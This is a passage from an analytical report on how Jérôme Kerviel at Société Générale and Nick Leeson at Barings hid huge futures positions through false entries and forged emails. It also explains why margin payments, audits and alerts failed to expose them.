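Kerviel could also hide a profit by entering a single negative provision. Provisions were manual adjustments to the value that Eliot had calculated, meant to correct known errors in the pricing model. They usually ran to tens or hundreds of thousands of euros and rarely passed €1 million. Société Générale's inspectors identified at least nine false ones, from €63 million to €1.49 billion, all of which reduced his reported result. The inspectors could not match six of the nine exactly to a hidden profit and judged those false mainly by their size.

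The bank reviewed provisions only at the end of the month. Four of Kerviel's nine stayed in the system for a single night, and on 31 August he removed two that he had used that month. One, for €74.5 million, was there overnight from 31 July to 1 August. This was less reckless than it looks, because July was one of the two months without a month-end comparison. He entered the largest on the morning of 10 January 2008 to hide the 2007 profit, which the eight forwards had hidden until he cancelled them the evening before.

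### Seven forged emails

When cancelling a trade did not end the questions, Kerviel sometimes produced documents. The inspectors identified seven emails that he had forged in other people's names and forwarded to colleagues. They searched the bank's email archive and found no messages to him from the supposed senders on those dates. Four of the seven also had visible anomalies, such as a signature that differed from the sender's usual one.

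Kerviel fitted the forgeries closely to the questions he faced. In the accounts for April 2007, two futures with a "pending" broker had produced an unexplained result of €142.8 million. The Tribunal de grande instance de Paris recounts that he called them corrections of booking errors on two warrants, and supplied details of warrants that did not exist. The errors he had invented came to €156.8 million, which was too much. He therefore invented two more deals to bring the figure down by €13.9 million, and in May he forwarded emails, dated April, to support the story. (The court describes three forged emails at this stage, one more than the inspectors list.)

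Three other forgeries, dated June 2007, supported his claim that trades he had entered with companies in the group were really with JP Morgan or Deutsche Bank. Naming Deutsche Bank created another problem, because a real trade with it would have required collateral. Kerviel persuaded the back office not to pay any by promising to re-enter the trade that day as an exchange-traded one, but he did not. The last two forgeries, from 17 and 18 January 2008, were fake confirmations from Baader and Deutsche Bank.

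The colleagues who received these emails held what looked like outside confirmation, but it had reached them through the trader.

### The story of the stolen passwords

In a common version of the story, Kerviel got into the bank's systems with colleagues' passwords, and the bank itself said so at first. Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008), issued three days after the bank announced the loss, stated that he "misappropriated the IT access codes belonging to operators" to cancel trades. *Back-office savvy aided SG fraud* reported the bank's claim that he could hack into its computers. When investigating judges opened their case against him on 28 January, the allegations included using other people's access codes.

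The bank's first internal team had identified seven suspected cases, but by 20 February Société Générale's inspectors had concluded that none was proven and that the team had misread its data. In their final report in May, the inspectors said they had detected no use of anyone's login without that person's knowledge. This finding does not support describing Kerviel as a hacker, though someone may have knowingly let him use a login.

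Under his own login, Kerviel could enter a trade without naming a real counterparty, give it a distant start date and cancel it later. He could even enter provisions, because the system did not reserve them for trading assistants. The criminal charge of fraudulently entering data included this kind of conduct. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2012), which heard his appeal, listed the entry and later cancellation of trades as the first item of the charge.

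After the fraud, the bank planned biometric logins. It had some reason to tighten access, since PricewaterhouseCoopers still found gaps in the password protection of sensitive applications in May 2008. But a fingerprint reader would only have confirmed that Kerviel was the person using his login. To stop him, the bank needed to restrict what traders could do with their own logins, or have someone else review his trades.

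### The trading assistant

In February 2008 the inspectors found no sign that anyone had knowingly helped Kerviel. In May they reported signs of collusion by his trading assistant, whom they had been unable to question because of the criminal investigation. *Risk* reported the May findings under the headline "SG's Kerviel report blames supervisors and accomplice".

Société Générale's inspectors said that the assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The ones they list are 13 false share trades and 102 trades with ClickOptions or a placeholder as the other party. Those are only about 11% of all the fictitious trades they counted, so the higher figure must come from a different count. Seven of the nine false provisions, including the one for €1.49 billion, were also entered under the assistant's login, so the missing software barrier can account for at most two of the nine.

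On 31 December 2007 Kerviel's assistant sent him an email whose subject line gave a valuation of plus €1,464,129,513. The inspectors calculated the hidden profit at that date as €1,487 million, and they argued that the assistant could not have arrived at his figure without knowing about the fictitious trades. They also found that when the middle office asked the assistant to explain a discrepancy in July 2007, he asked Kerviel and passed on the answer unchanged.

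The assistant denied knowingly helping to hide anything. Entering trades at a trader's request was part of his job, because about a tenth of trades did not go through the automated system. That could explain many of the entries, though it is harder to see how he could have considered a provision of hundreds of millions routine. The email, probably the strongest evidence against him, suggests that he had seen a figure more than 30 times Kerviel's declared earnings for the year, but it does not show what Kerviel had told him about it.

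The investigating judges placed him under formal investigation on 1 August 2008 for complicity in the fraudulent data entry. The Tribunal de grande instance de Paris records that the case against him was dismissed, so he did not stand trial with Kerviel.

It made little difference to the bank's controls whether Kerviel's assistant had colluded or simply done as he was asked. Other departments took their questions to him first, and because he worked for the operations division, his answers carried more weight than the trading desk's. Leeson's clerks typed in false prices because he was their boss, but false entries were made under the assistant's login even though Kerviel had no authority over him.

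### From €10 million to €49 billion

Kerviel's first large unauthorised position, in July 2005, was in shares of the insurer Allianz. By his own account, he made €500,000 when the market fell after the London bombings. He kept mainly to shares until 2006, when he began taking hidden positions in DAX futures. The table combines the inspectors' figures with those in the 2010 judgment.

| Date | Hidden position | Hidden result |
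|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | About €10 million in Allianz shares | Small |
| August 2006 | About €140 million in shares | About €1.8 million for the year |
| Late February 2007 | €2.6 billion of index futures sold | Gain of €28 million on closing |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion sold | |
| July 2007 | More than €30 billion sold | Unrealised loss of about €2.2 billion |
| End of August 2007 | Closed | Gain of about €500 million |
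| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion sold | |
| 31 December 2007 | Almost nothing | Gain of about €1.5 billion for the year |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion bought | |
| 23 January 2008 | Closed | Loss of €6.4 billion |

Through the spring and early summer of 2007 he bet that share prices would fall, but they kept rising. In July his position was down more than €2 billion, and the bank had not discovered it. Then the American subprime mortgage crisis reached the stock markets, prices dropped, and he closed the position at a profit. He made the same bet again in September and gained about €1 billion more by the end of the year.

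Leeson had hidden losses, but Kerviel finished 2007 with a profit of about €1.5 billion to hide. Declaring it would have exposed him, because nobody could earn that much on a desk with a €125 million risk limit. According to Société Générale's inspectors, he transferred €1.51 billion of futures profit into another portfolio and offset most of it with false forwards showing a €1.47 billion loss. The remaining €39.3 million stayed in his reported results and more than covered €36 million of losses on shares.

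Kerviel declared trading earnings of €43 million for 2007. Of that, €25 million was supposed to come from arbitrage in rival banks' warrants, but the inspectors could trace only about €3 million to it. They found no sign that he had taken money from the bank, though he stood to gain through his pay. According to Société Générale's interim findings, his bonus for 2006 was €60,000, and for 2007 he asked for €600,000 and was awarded €300,000.

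In January 2008 Kerviel reversed direction. Share prices were falling and he thought they had fallen too far, so between 2 and 18 January he bought index futures worth €49 billion. About €30 billion of this was in the Eurostoxx 50, an index of large eurozone companies, and €18 billion in the DAX. A 1% fall in the indices would cost him €490 million.

Kerviel told the investigating judges that he had set himself a ceiling of €50 billion. He had worked it out from value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a position should exceed only 1% of the time. He put that loss at €1.2 billion for €50 billion of index futures over ten days, and he counted on his 2007 profit, which he had hidden from the bank, to cover it.

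The calculation was a poor guide to what could happen, since €1.2 billion is only 2.4% of €50 billion. Jean-Pierre Mustier, who ran the investment bank, told the judges that a stress test, which estimates losses in an extreme market, showed a loss of more than €7 billion on Kerviel's position. The figure for the whole of Société Générale was €700 million.

The bank closed the position between 21 and 23 January, while markets in Asia and Europe were falling sharply. It kept its sales to about 8% or less of each day's trading in the three index futures to limit their effect on prices. The Tribunal de grande instance de Paris puts the unrealised loss before the closing at €2.7 billion and the further loss at €3.6 billion. The total of €6.3 billion is close to the inspectors' figure of €6.4 billion and equals about 13% of the position. The hidden profit from 2007 reduced the final loss to €4.9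 billion.

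## Cash payments as a check on hidden positions

Leeson and Kerviel could enter false trades in their banks' systems, but they could not pay an exchange with them. This suggests a check on hidden positions that does not depend on the bank's own records being honest:

1. A real futures position requires real margin.
2. The margin goes to a party outside the bank, which works out the amount from its own records.
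3. Someone other than the trader therefore has to send it.
4. Whoever sends it can see that it is too much for the positions on the bank's books.

At both Barings and Société Générale, staff other than the trader sent very large sums, but nobody worked out from the payments that a position was missing from the books. In principle, the need for these payments prevents a trader from hiding a large futures position for long, however good his false entries are. *Not Just One Man* calls Leeson's futures the most transparent of derivatives partly because they needed daily margin. The same reasoning might apply to other things that are hard to fake, such as computing power in an AI lab.

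### When a hidden position needs cash

The clearing house collects daily margin payments from the bank when a position loses money and pays the bank when it gains. Kerviel's hidden positions made about €1.5 billion in 2007, so the bank received more than it paid on them that year. Someone looking only for unexplained outgoing payments could have missed the positions for months.

The deposit is a better guide to the size of a position, because a position needs one whether it is winning or losing. But Société Générale paid most of its deposits in bonds and sent cash only when the bonds ran short, so a check on cash alone would also have missed most of the deposit.

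Leeson put off asking London for money by submitting false position returns, which reduced the margin that SIMEX demanded. According to Maitland Chambers, SIMEX also made Barings Futures collect considerably more margin from its customers than it had to pass on to the exchange, and Leeson financed his unauthorised trading from the surplus. He did not need extra money from London for it until early 1994.

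This showed up in the accounts. Suppose customers have paid in ¥10 billion and SIMEX requires ¥7 billion of it as margin (the figures are invented). Barings Futures then owes its customers ¥10 billion, and SIMEX owes Barings Futures ¥7 billion. If Barings Futures also holds positions of its own that need ¥5 billion in margin, SIMEX owes it ¥12 billion, which is more than Barings Futures owes its customers. The real 1993 balance sheet showed the same kind of excess. The High Court held that the excess was margin on positions that belonged to no customer, and that Deloitte was negligent in not investigating it.

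The cash argument mostly holds here. Leeson had brought the balance on account 88888 to zero, but an auditor could still have seen from two totals on the balance sheet that the office was trading for itself, without knowing about a single trade.

### What London paid for

By early 1994 the surplus no longer covered the losses, and Leeson began asking Baring Securities in London for US dollars. Most of the money came from London, and some came from the Tokyo company. Each request included a total and a breakdown of what the money was for. From November 1994 the total was usually a round number, split equally between margin for clients and margin for Barings's own positions.

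In February 1995 Tony Railton, a senior settlements clerk, discovered that a clerk in Singapore took the total the office needed that day and made up the individual figures in the breakdown to match. The British board thought an equal split between the bank and its clients on most days was "beyond all possibility", because the margin on their positions would not always have moved together.

A true breakdown of the Singapore office's cash requests would have been very awkward for Leeson. When the Nikkei fell, the arbitrage his managers believed he was running should have lost money in Osaka and made money in Singapore. On the 30,112 contracts they thought he had sold on SIMEX, every 100-point fall would have brought the Singapore office about ¥1.5 billion. The office would still have needed a deposit for those contracts, and margin for its bond and Euroyen trades. But as the Nikkei fell, the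 Singapore office asked for more and more cash, when the reported Nikkei trades should have been bringing cash in.

*Not Just One Man* points out that London could have entered the reported positions into SPAN, a standard program for calculating margin, and found that Leeson was asking for far more money than SIMEX's rules required.

The clients' half of each request did not make sense either. SIMEX could demand margin during the trading day, and clients could not always send it in time, so the group treasury advanced it for them and was supposed to recover it quickly. Staff called these advances the "top-up". On 21 February 1995 the treasury advanced all of the supposed client margin, about $440 million. Three days later, the amount sent to Singapore for clients was $540 million, of which Barings had recovered only $50 million.

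Nobody matched the advances to what individual clients owed, though this should not have been a huge task. Barings Futures had only one outside client of its own, the Tokyo office of Banque Nationale de Paris, and the others were clients of Barings in London or Tokyo. If clients really had needed half a billion dollars, some of the bank's salesmen would presumably have known which ones.

The payments were alarming even on the bank's own understanding of them. According to Hansard, the Chancellor told Parliament that the bank thought it was lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million. The credit committee could see the advances growing on the balance sheet but never formally considered them. It set no limit per client or in total, and the clients seem not to have gone through any credit approval.

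### Why the treasury kept paying

The people who sent the money noticed something was wrong. David Hughes, who managed the treasury department, told the British inquiry that the equal split had been "a cause for concern". Brenda Granger, a settlements manager, recalled jokes about sending somebody's mother to run the Singapore department. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, distrusted the figures but blamed "poor book-keeping and sloppy treasury management".

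Hawes was due to question Leeson in Singapore in October 1994, but Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London, according to Gleeson and Eisenhammer. Hawes suggested another visit in November but did not go until February. At the end of 1993, Barings could not reconcile £22 million, when the hidden loss was £23 million. By 24 February 1995 the unreconciled amount was £306 million, roughly equal to the $490 million that the treasury had advanced for clients and not recovered.

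Hawes did not report to Leeson and had no part in his trades, so the duties of paying and trading were separate. But he could not check the bills he paid, and bad bookkeeping was a believable explanation in an office that had grown quickly. The supposed arbitrage also gave London a reason to expect large bills. As the Reserve Bank of Australia explains, it involved very large positions on exchanges in two countries and four Barings subsidiaries, which the group treated sometimes as clients and sometimes as part of the house. Senior managers in London did not seem to understand how much margin these positions should require.

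Refusing to pay would also have carried a risk. In 1993 the American subsidiary of Metallgesellschaft, a German industrial company, paid $900 million in margin on oil futures. The parent company refused to send more and closed the contracts at a loss, although *Not Just One Man* describes them as genuine hedges against the subsidiary's long-term obligations. Metallgesellschaft then needed a $2 billion rescue from its banks. A real hedge can require as much cash as a reckless bet when the futures are losing money, because the offsetting gain may not arrive in cash until later. The person paying therefore has to find out whether the offsetting position exists.

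A fixed limit on lending would have forced Barings to ask why the cash was needed, even if no one understood the trades. British banks normally had to notify the Bank of England in advance of any exposure above 25% of their capital, which for Barings was less than £90 million. But Eisenhammer (1995) reported in *Barings casualties face fines and City blackballing* that in 1993 a Bank of England official gave Barings an informal concession covering its exposure to the Osaka and Singapore exchanges. The same official let the bank and Baring Securities be supervised as a single business, an arrangement called solo consolidation. After that, the bank could lend to its securities arm without limit.

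Barings' Singapore office had received $354 million by the end of 1994 and received another $835 million in the next two months. The total of about $1.2 billion, or £742 million, was about twice the group's capital. The Chancellor told Parliament that solo consolidation need not have weakened control over the advances, though in practice it had.

### The margin details London already had

London had much better information than the made-up breakdowns. The Singapore inspectors found that Baring Securities received the daily margin file, which still listed account 88888, throughout the operation's three years. The file came through Contac, the office's settlement system, according to WatersTechnology's *Report Reveals Baring's Contac System Delivered Details Of Leeson's Trades*.

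Barings' London office could have added up the margin in the file and compared the total with the day's request for funds, or looked for accounts that matched no client. The inspectors did not think it mattered much whether managers knew of the account beforehand, because any serious look at the payments would have led them to it. The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings* reported that they found it within hours after Leeson disappeared. In January 1995, SIMEX had also written that Barings itself appeared to be paying for the account's positions.

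The inspectors thought that Barings should have investigated the requests from June 1994. The High Court chose an earlier date, holding that by the end of April 1994 Baring Securities was itself enabling the fraud by sending the dollars, and that Deloitte's negligence was no longer a cause of the losses after that. The judge said that Barings had kept funding Leeson "without any serious attempt" to find out why he needed the money, according to BCR Publishing's *High Court finds Deloitte & Touche negligent in its audit of Barings*.

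### One total for every desk at Société Générale

Société Générale controlled its cash payments more tightly than Barings did. A dedicated back office paid the margin based on a daily statement from Fimat Frankfurt, which cleared the bank's trades on Eurex, the German futures exchange. Kerviel did not request the margin or supply the figures for it. Fimat was a subsidiary of Société Générale, so it was not fully independent, but nothing suggests that Kerviel could alter its figures.

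Fimat's statement gave the total deposit due each day and broke it down by account, with each account covering one trader or group of traders. Account SF 581 served only "operational centre 2A", the unit in the bank's internal accounts that held most of Kerviel's trading. From April 2007, this centre accounted on average for a quarter of the net deposit that the whole equity derivatives division owed at Fimat Frankfurt. In early November, its share reached 60%. The division had 385 people in arbitrage and volatility trading, and Kerviel was a junior trader on one desk.

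So the bank already had something very close to a breakdown by trader. The middle-office team that received it was responsible for finding enough bonds to cover the total, and never analysed the separate accounts. It did not know that SF 581 belonged to Kerviel's centre alone. A list matching account numbers to traders' names would have made the figures much harder to overlook.

In January 2008 his position grew so fast that the bonds ran out. Between 1 and 18 January, the futures back office paid more than €500 million in cash five times to make up the deposit. It had done so only once in 2007, when it paid €699 million on 13 March. The bank had set no threshold above which such a payment would raise an alert, and nobody in the back office was responsible for asking why the payments had become so frequent.

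The back office compared the amounts the clearer claimed with those the bank's accounting system calculated, and looked into any difference. Kerviel's real futures were presumably in both records, so they produced no difference. Many of the fictitious trades that hid them never left the front-office system. The check could show that Fimat was charging the right amount for the bank's contracts, but not whether the bank had meant to buy or sell them. To find that out, someone had to compare Fimat's figure for SF 581 with the small net position Kerviel was reporting.

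The daily margin calls were harder to interpret than the deposits because the back office paid each clearer one amount for all the desks, so gains on one desk offset losses on another. The figures below are invented.

| Account | Position in index futures | Cash after a 1% rise in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Desk A | €25 billion bought | €250 million received |
| Desk B | €10 billion sold | €100 million paid |
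| One trader | €20 billion sold | €200 million paid |
| All accounts | €5 billion sold | €50 million paid |

The clerk who sends the €50 million has no reason to think it odd. Without the trader's position, the bank would have received €150 million that day, which would also have looked normal. The separate lines are much more informative because they show that a trader who is supposed to have almost no net exposure has just paid out €200 million. He might have an innocent explanation, such as warrants that gained as much as the futures lost, but somebody could check whether the warrants existed.

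The inspectors tested whether the bank's actual total payments would have exposed Kerviel. They compared the cash the bank paid to Fimat Frankfurt for all its market activities with the cash due on his futures, both daily and cumulatively. They found no direct correlation until mid-January 2008. Even his huge unrealised loss in July 2007 did not stand out in the total. A more attentive clerk who watched only the total would probably not have caught him.

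### The desk's cash balance

Every morning, traders and their managers, including Kerviel's direct manager, received a file showing the projected cash balance of each centre, mainly to help them check their bookings and plan their borrowing. Kerviel's centre, 2A, had its own figure. Its balance usually moved between minus €400 million and plus €500 million, and at times went well beyond that range. Another centre, which traded turbo warrants in Germany, averaged minus €110 million in 2007.

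From early June to late July 2007, when his bet was losing, the centre needed about €1 billion in cash on average. From 28 December to 1 January, it had a cash surplus of €1.3 billion, a little less than the profit he was hiding. The false forwards that cancelled this profit in his results had not settled, so they would not yet have taken cash out of the centre.

On 31 July 2007 the division's treasurer emailed a more senior manager about one of these movements, two loans of €500 million to centre 2A. The manager headed Delta One, the group of desks that included Kerviel's, and asked Kerviel only whether he needed to renew the loans. Kerviel replied that he no longer did, because a client had reimbursed a product.

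The inspectors thought a detailed analysis of the balance could have exposed him, but they conceded that the balance was hard to interpret. Three other Delta One centres had balances above €1.3 billion on several dates in the ordinary course of business. The balance was a projection based on trades that traders could still change or cancel. It also combined very different kinds of payment. Borrowing €500 million raised a trader's balance by that amount and buying €200 million of shares lowered it by that amount, though neither was a profit or a loss. A €500 million loan was large for this centre, but desks within the division often lent to each other, partly because they got slightly better rates than from the bank's central treasury.

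This is a fair defence of someone who saw only the balance. It is weaker for a manager who knew that the centre existed to quote prices for turbo warrants and do a little arbitrage, and who could have asked for the payments that made up the balance. The deposits would have helped him most, because they came only from open futures and not from share purchases or loans.

Once a month the middle office used a spreadsheet to divide the cost of financing those deposits among the centres, and 2A's share averaged 10% from April 2007. It sent the spreadsheet only to the head of trading, who was five levels above Kerviel and too senior to study it line by line. The head of Delta One asked for it after the fraud and began to receive it in February 2008.

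## Warnings that were closed on the trader's own word

Staff at both banks noticed many times that something in the trader's books did not add up, but they hardly ever found the cause, because they usually put their questions to the trader or to a colleague who relied on him. A clerk can spot an anomaly from two records that disagree, but to find its cause he needs evidence from someone other than the person who may have produced it.

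### The audit of 1994

Barings's group auditor, James Baker, reviewed the Singapore office in the summer of 1994 and wrote a 24-page report. According to The Independent, he saw a "significant general risk" in letting Leeson both deal and settle trades. *Not Just One Man* quotes the audit as calling this double role "an excessive concentration of powers" and warning that Leeson could override the controls. The auditors did not find the account Leeson used to exploit this weakness.

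They recommended that Leeson give up four duties: supervising the back-office staff, signing cheques, signing off the SIMEX reconciliations, and signing off the bank reconciliations. Losing the SIMEX duty alone might have stopped him, because whoever took it over would have had to ask whose contracts were in account 88888.

Simon Jones, the regional operations manager and a director of Barings Futures, told the auditors that Leeson would give up all four duties "with immediate effect". Leeson kept all four, and no senior manager in London checked. Any of them could have found this out by asking who had signed the next month's reconciliation.

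The auditors also wanted an experienced person to run the back office. Management replied that Singapore did not have enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager, even one who took on some compliance duties. London later proposed sending an executive to do such a job, but he declined to move, according to Gleeson and Eisenhammer. The head of the Singapore office did not accept that somebody else should run settlements until February 1995.

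Leeson's reported profits also protected him. The audit advised that Barings could maintain its profitability by keeping him "as long as possible", and The Independent reported that managers did not want to upset his business. Those profits were false, and holding the four duties allowed him to falsify them.

Barings already had a reason to doubt Leeson's honesty. In early 1992 the British regulator of securities dealers found that he had falsely stated on his application to register that he had no unpaid court debts, according to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*. Barings withdrew the application, sent him to Singapore and did not tell SIMEX.

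Much later, a disciplinary tribunal severely reprimanded Jones and ordered him to pay £5,000 in costs, according to Accountancy Age's *JDS reprimands Barings' FD* (2002). The tribunal held that, as a director, he had ultimately been responsible for deciding on the Singapore company's internal controls. After the collapse, Singapore barred the chief dealers of futures firms from running settlement, which is roughly what the auditors had asked Barings to do.

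### SIMEX asks about account 88888

On 5 January 1995 SIMEX contacted Barings Futures about a margin shortfall of some $100 million in account 88888, as Eisenhammer reported in *Barings was warned twice about disaster* (1995). Leeson was away and nobody else could explain it. Six days later Soo Yu Chuan, the exchange's head of audit and compliance, wrote to Jones. *Not Just One Man* puts the shortfall in the letter at about $116 million and the account's required initial deposit at more than $342 million. Soo asked for written explanations of the shortfall and of why Barings could not account for it without Leeson.

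The second request came from outside the bank but nearly repeated the auditors' finding. Jones let Leeson draft the reply without pressing him for an explanation. Nobody sent a copy of the letter to the heads of operations in London.

SIMEX had recorded the account as a London client's, so Jones could have asked London who the client was and why the account was $116 million short. London had no such client. Nine days after the date of the letter, Leeson began the heavy buying that followed the Kobe earthquake.

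SIMEX could also have pressed harder. According to *Simex Audit Division Came Close To Collaring Leeson, Says Report*, the Singapore inspectors thought the exchange could have identified signs of irregularities, although they did not hold it responsible for managing its members' affairs. The National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings* notes that they also blamed it for not auditing Barings Futures sooner.

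On 27 January the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, also queried Barings's positions. Managers in London were not worried, because Leeson's own reports showed the positions as hedged.

### The missing £50 million

Coopers & Lybrand's Singapore firm audited the office's accounts for 1994. According to the government's statement in Hansard (1995), it called the controls satisfactory even though duties were not separated. But in January it found a ¥7.7 billion gap, about £50 million, in an account that recorded yen settlements with SIMEX. The gap came from the option trade that Leeson had invented at the end of December.

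For two weeks Leeson gave the auditors no satisfactory explanation. He then said that an American investment firm, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, owed Barings the money. He claimed to have arranged an option deal between the firm and Banque Nationale de Paris in Tokyo without his superiors' permission, and he produced forged papers to support this. Admitting that he had acted without permission, a lesser offence, would have explained why he had been slow to answer.

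Spear, Leeds owed nothing, and one question to either firm could have disproved the story. Ron Baker, who ran derivatives trading at Barings, later told a parliamentary committee that his name and office had been used fraudulently to get the auditors to clear the transaction, according to the South China Morning Post's *Accusation of cover-up at Barings*.

The explanation changed in London, where Peter Norris, chief executive of the investment bank, told Ron Baker on 6 February that the gap was only an "operational error". Two days later the risk committee heard that the Singapore office had got involved in a deal between the two firms and paid the money to the French bank by mistake. The head of group risk gave the management committee the same assurance on 13 February. According to the Singapore inspectors, Norris discouraged any independent investigation and told the risk committee to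 keep further discussion of the matter out of its minutes.

Either version should have led to more questions, but the committees seem to have wanted only to know whether there was an explanation. If Leeson had arranged the option deal, he had done unauthorized business, yet nobody reprimanded him. If the office had sent $83 million to the wrong firm, its payments needed urgent attention. *Not Just One Man* points out that an explanation can fully account for a discrepancy and still be alarming, which applies well beyond Barings.

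### The 74 alerts at Société Générale

After the fraud, Société Générale's inspectors searched the bank's emails for alerts about Kerviel, counting any exchange in which a control department had raised an anomaly in his trades. They found 74 between June 2006 and January 2008. They judged 39 to be directly linked to the fraud. Another 25 were indirectly linked, because the anomaly came from a large number of trades and only some were fraudulent. They could not connect the other 10 to the fraud.

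| Check | Department | Direct | Indirect | No link | How the alerts ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades stuck in the buffer | Operations | 9 | 0 | 1 | Staff did not verify Kerviel's answers or tell superiors |
| Details of trades as entered | Operations | 3 | 0 | 3 | The same |
| Profit in Eliot against the accounts | Operations and accounting | 12 | 0 | 1 | Staff accepted even improbable answers; superiors did not react when told |
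| Futures against the clearer's record | Operations | 1 | 0 | 0 | Staff accepted an email saying the trade would be cancelled |
| Settlement and delivery | Operations | 3 | 0 | 0 | Staff accepted corrections without proof |
| Records of two group companies | Accounting | 5 | 0 | 0 | Accountants accepted operations' answer that the counterparty was wrong |
| Large changes in account balances | Accounting | 0 | 7 | 0 | Staff checked only that internal data explained the balances |
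| Market-risk limits | Risk | 2 | 18 | 5 | Staff blamed computer problems and saw that the figure returned to normal |
| Risk of the other party's default | Risk and front-office support | 2 | 0 | 0 | Support staff did not try to understand his answer |
| Brokers' commissions | Front office and operations | 1 | 0 | 0 | Staff checked only that the sums matched the invoices |
| Regulatory capital | Accounting | 1 | 0 | 0 | Led to the discovery |
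| Total | | 39 | 25 | 10 | |

Of the 38 directly linked alerts that failed, 33 ended when somebody accepted an explanation or a correction without proof. In February 2007, for example, the back office compared the bank's futures with an outside record from the clearer and caught a fictitious trade. It then accepted an email from the middle office saying that the trade would be cancelled.

Some of the anomalies were very hard to explain innocently. In May 2007 one of Kerviel's trades was set to mature on a Saturday. That month, staff also queried a discrepancy involving 74,000 DAX futures, which represented shares then worth well over €10 billion. In June the records of Société Générale and ClickOptions differed by €1.1 billion on one set of his trades and €0.5 billion on another. The accountants asked the operations division about the differences but did not tell their superiors. Operations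 attributed such differences to a wrongly entered counterparty.

Two alerts even described his method. In July 2007 someone noticed a trade that he had booked just before the system stored its daily data and cancelled just afterwards, which left a difference of €250 million. In August a colleague asked about trades with ClickOptions that he had changed immediately after the data were stored. (The inspectors count the July alert as directly linked, though their own comment on it says that they had not connected it with his hidden position. On a stricter count the 39 would be 38.)

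The market-risk department raised the most alerts, 25, but they were the least informative. Staff blamed recurring problems in recording trades, told Kerviel and his superiors that he had exceeded a limit, and made sure the figure came back down. Only two of these alerts were directly linked to the fraud, and both concerned a holding of Deutsche Bank shares rather than the index futures. This is to be expected, because the department calculated risk from positions that Kerviel had already covered with false trades.

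The list of alerts only weakly supports the inspectors' view that Kerviel seldom faced the same questioner twice. One employee raised seven of the ten alerts about trades stuck in the buffer. Another raised, alone or with a colleague, six of the thirteen about differences between Eliot and the accounts, and also received four of Kerviel's seven forged emails. These employees had seen his name many times, but they treated each anomaly as a separate query. Once they closed it, there was no open case to which they could add the next one.

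The staff who closed these warnings were mostly following the bank's procedures. The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had failed to follow the procedures for checks that might have revealed the fraud. The procedures did not require anyone to verify the trader's answer, and often did not require anyone to tell a superior, however large the sum. Following them more strictly would therefore have changed very little.

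Unusual trades were common, which gave the staff another excuse. After the discovery, the inspectors searched the investment bank's trading activities worldwide for Kerviel's techniques and for warning signs such as untaken holidays and abnormal growth in profits. They picked out 315 people for examination and, after interviews and checks on the trades, concluded that none of them had used his methods. A clerk who always assumed that an odd entry was a mistake would therefore usually have been right, but would never have found the exception. Calling the other party would have taken little effort relative to the hundreds of millions involved.

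### Questions from Eurex and Fimat

In November 2007 the Eurex exchange sent Société Générale two letters about Kerviel's trading. In one question, Eurex asked about his purchase of 6,000 DAX futures within two hours. The position was worth nearly €1.2 billion, more than nine times the market-risk limit for his whole desk.

The bank's compliance department collected Kerviel's explanations and sent them to his direct manager to verify, but the manager did not react. The explanations left some of Eurex's questions unanswered and contradicted what the exchange had written about the direction of his positions. Eurex was wrong about the direction, which may have made its letters easier to dismiss.

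In its second reply, on 10 December, the compliance department offered Eurex a conference call to make sure it had answered everything, but Eurex did not accept. An exchange can see what a trader has bought and sold on its own market, but not what else the bank holds. Kerviel's manager had read the letters and could see the bank's books, so he was much better placed to compare them.

Fimat, which executed many of Kerviel's futures trades, also noticed that one of its desks was earning far more than before. In November it began to examine whether the trades complied with the rules. The investigators suggested contacting Société Générale to review the growing volume of its orders together. Fimat's management thought this was premature, and the inquiry was unfinished when the bank discovered the fraud.

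### The eight forwards

On 31 December 2007 the eight forwards that hid Kerviel's profit for the year did not appear in the risk department's daily report, because their counterparty, ClickOptions, was part of the Société Générale group and trades within the group carry no counterparty risk. On 2 January he asked a colleague in operations to replace ClickOptions with a broker, and by the next day the counterparty was Baader.

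The risk department noticed the change late because the files for its report did not arrive on 2 and 4 January. When they arrived on Monday 7 January, the estimated loss if Baader defaulted jumped to €2.3 billion. The figure was so large that staff suspected an error. They passed the alert to a front-office support team without stating the amount, and the team did not look it up.

On 8 January someone in that team asked Kerviel for an explanation. He wrote that the forwards represented options he had been late in passing on, that he owed the counterparty money, and that he would soon rebook the trades. The colleague who had asked later admitted not understanding this. A second colleague asked him twice on 9 January to fix the problem, and that evening he cancelled all eight forwards. By the morning of 10 January the alert was gone from the daily report, and the risk department closed the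 case.

At 11:47 on 8 January, the day before Kerviel cancelled the forwards, the back office sent a copy of its trades to the accountants who calculated the bank's regulatory capital. He could cancel the forwards in the live system but not in that copy.

A first attempt at the calculation failed on 10 January. On the 15th an accountant saw that the eight forwards had added €3 billion to the division's risk-weighted assets, the total regulators use to set how much capital a bank must hold. Under the new Basel II capital rules, the figure was about twice as high, because the bank had no rating for Baader. The accountant asked the support team, which forwarded Kerviel's emails and replied that he had cancelled the trades.

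This answer had satisfied the risk department, but it did not help the accountants, who had to decide what counted on 31 December. They asked Kerviel whether the trades could be set off against one another, and he said yes. When they asked how he had rebooked them, he replied without explaining how. One accountant could not follow the reply and spoke to a manager.

Kerviel also said that another accounting team had approved the way he had booked the trades. A member of that team looked for a record of the approval and found none. The next day, the team member asked the middle office to check the documents. It replied that it had received the confirmations and that the entries matched them, which nearly closed the matter again. The documents it had received were term sheets (summaries of a trade's terms) that Kerviel had forged.

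Another colleague telephoned Kerviel several times that day but could not make sense of what he said. That evening, the accountants decided to hold an urgent meeting with him.

At the meeting on 17 January Kerviel learned that the problem was the lack of a collateral agreement with Baader. He then said that the real counterparty was Deutsche Bank, and this change cut the €3 billion to about €390 million. He had again given his questioners almost exactly what they needed, but this time two of them telephoned him afterwards and asked for a signed contract or another document that the legal department had approved.

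On Friday the 18th, the question reached the equity derivatives division. One of its staff was surprised by the size of the trades and that the counterparty was a broker. He went to see Kerviel, kept asking, and at 12:59 received a forged Deutsche Bank confirmation. Kerviel meanwhile re-entered the forwards, six with Deutsche Bank and two as "pending". At a meeting that evening, a colleague from the division offered to call a contact at Deutsche Bank the next day. That call established that the trades were fictitious, and by 20 January Société Générale had found the €49 billion position.

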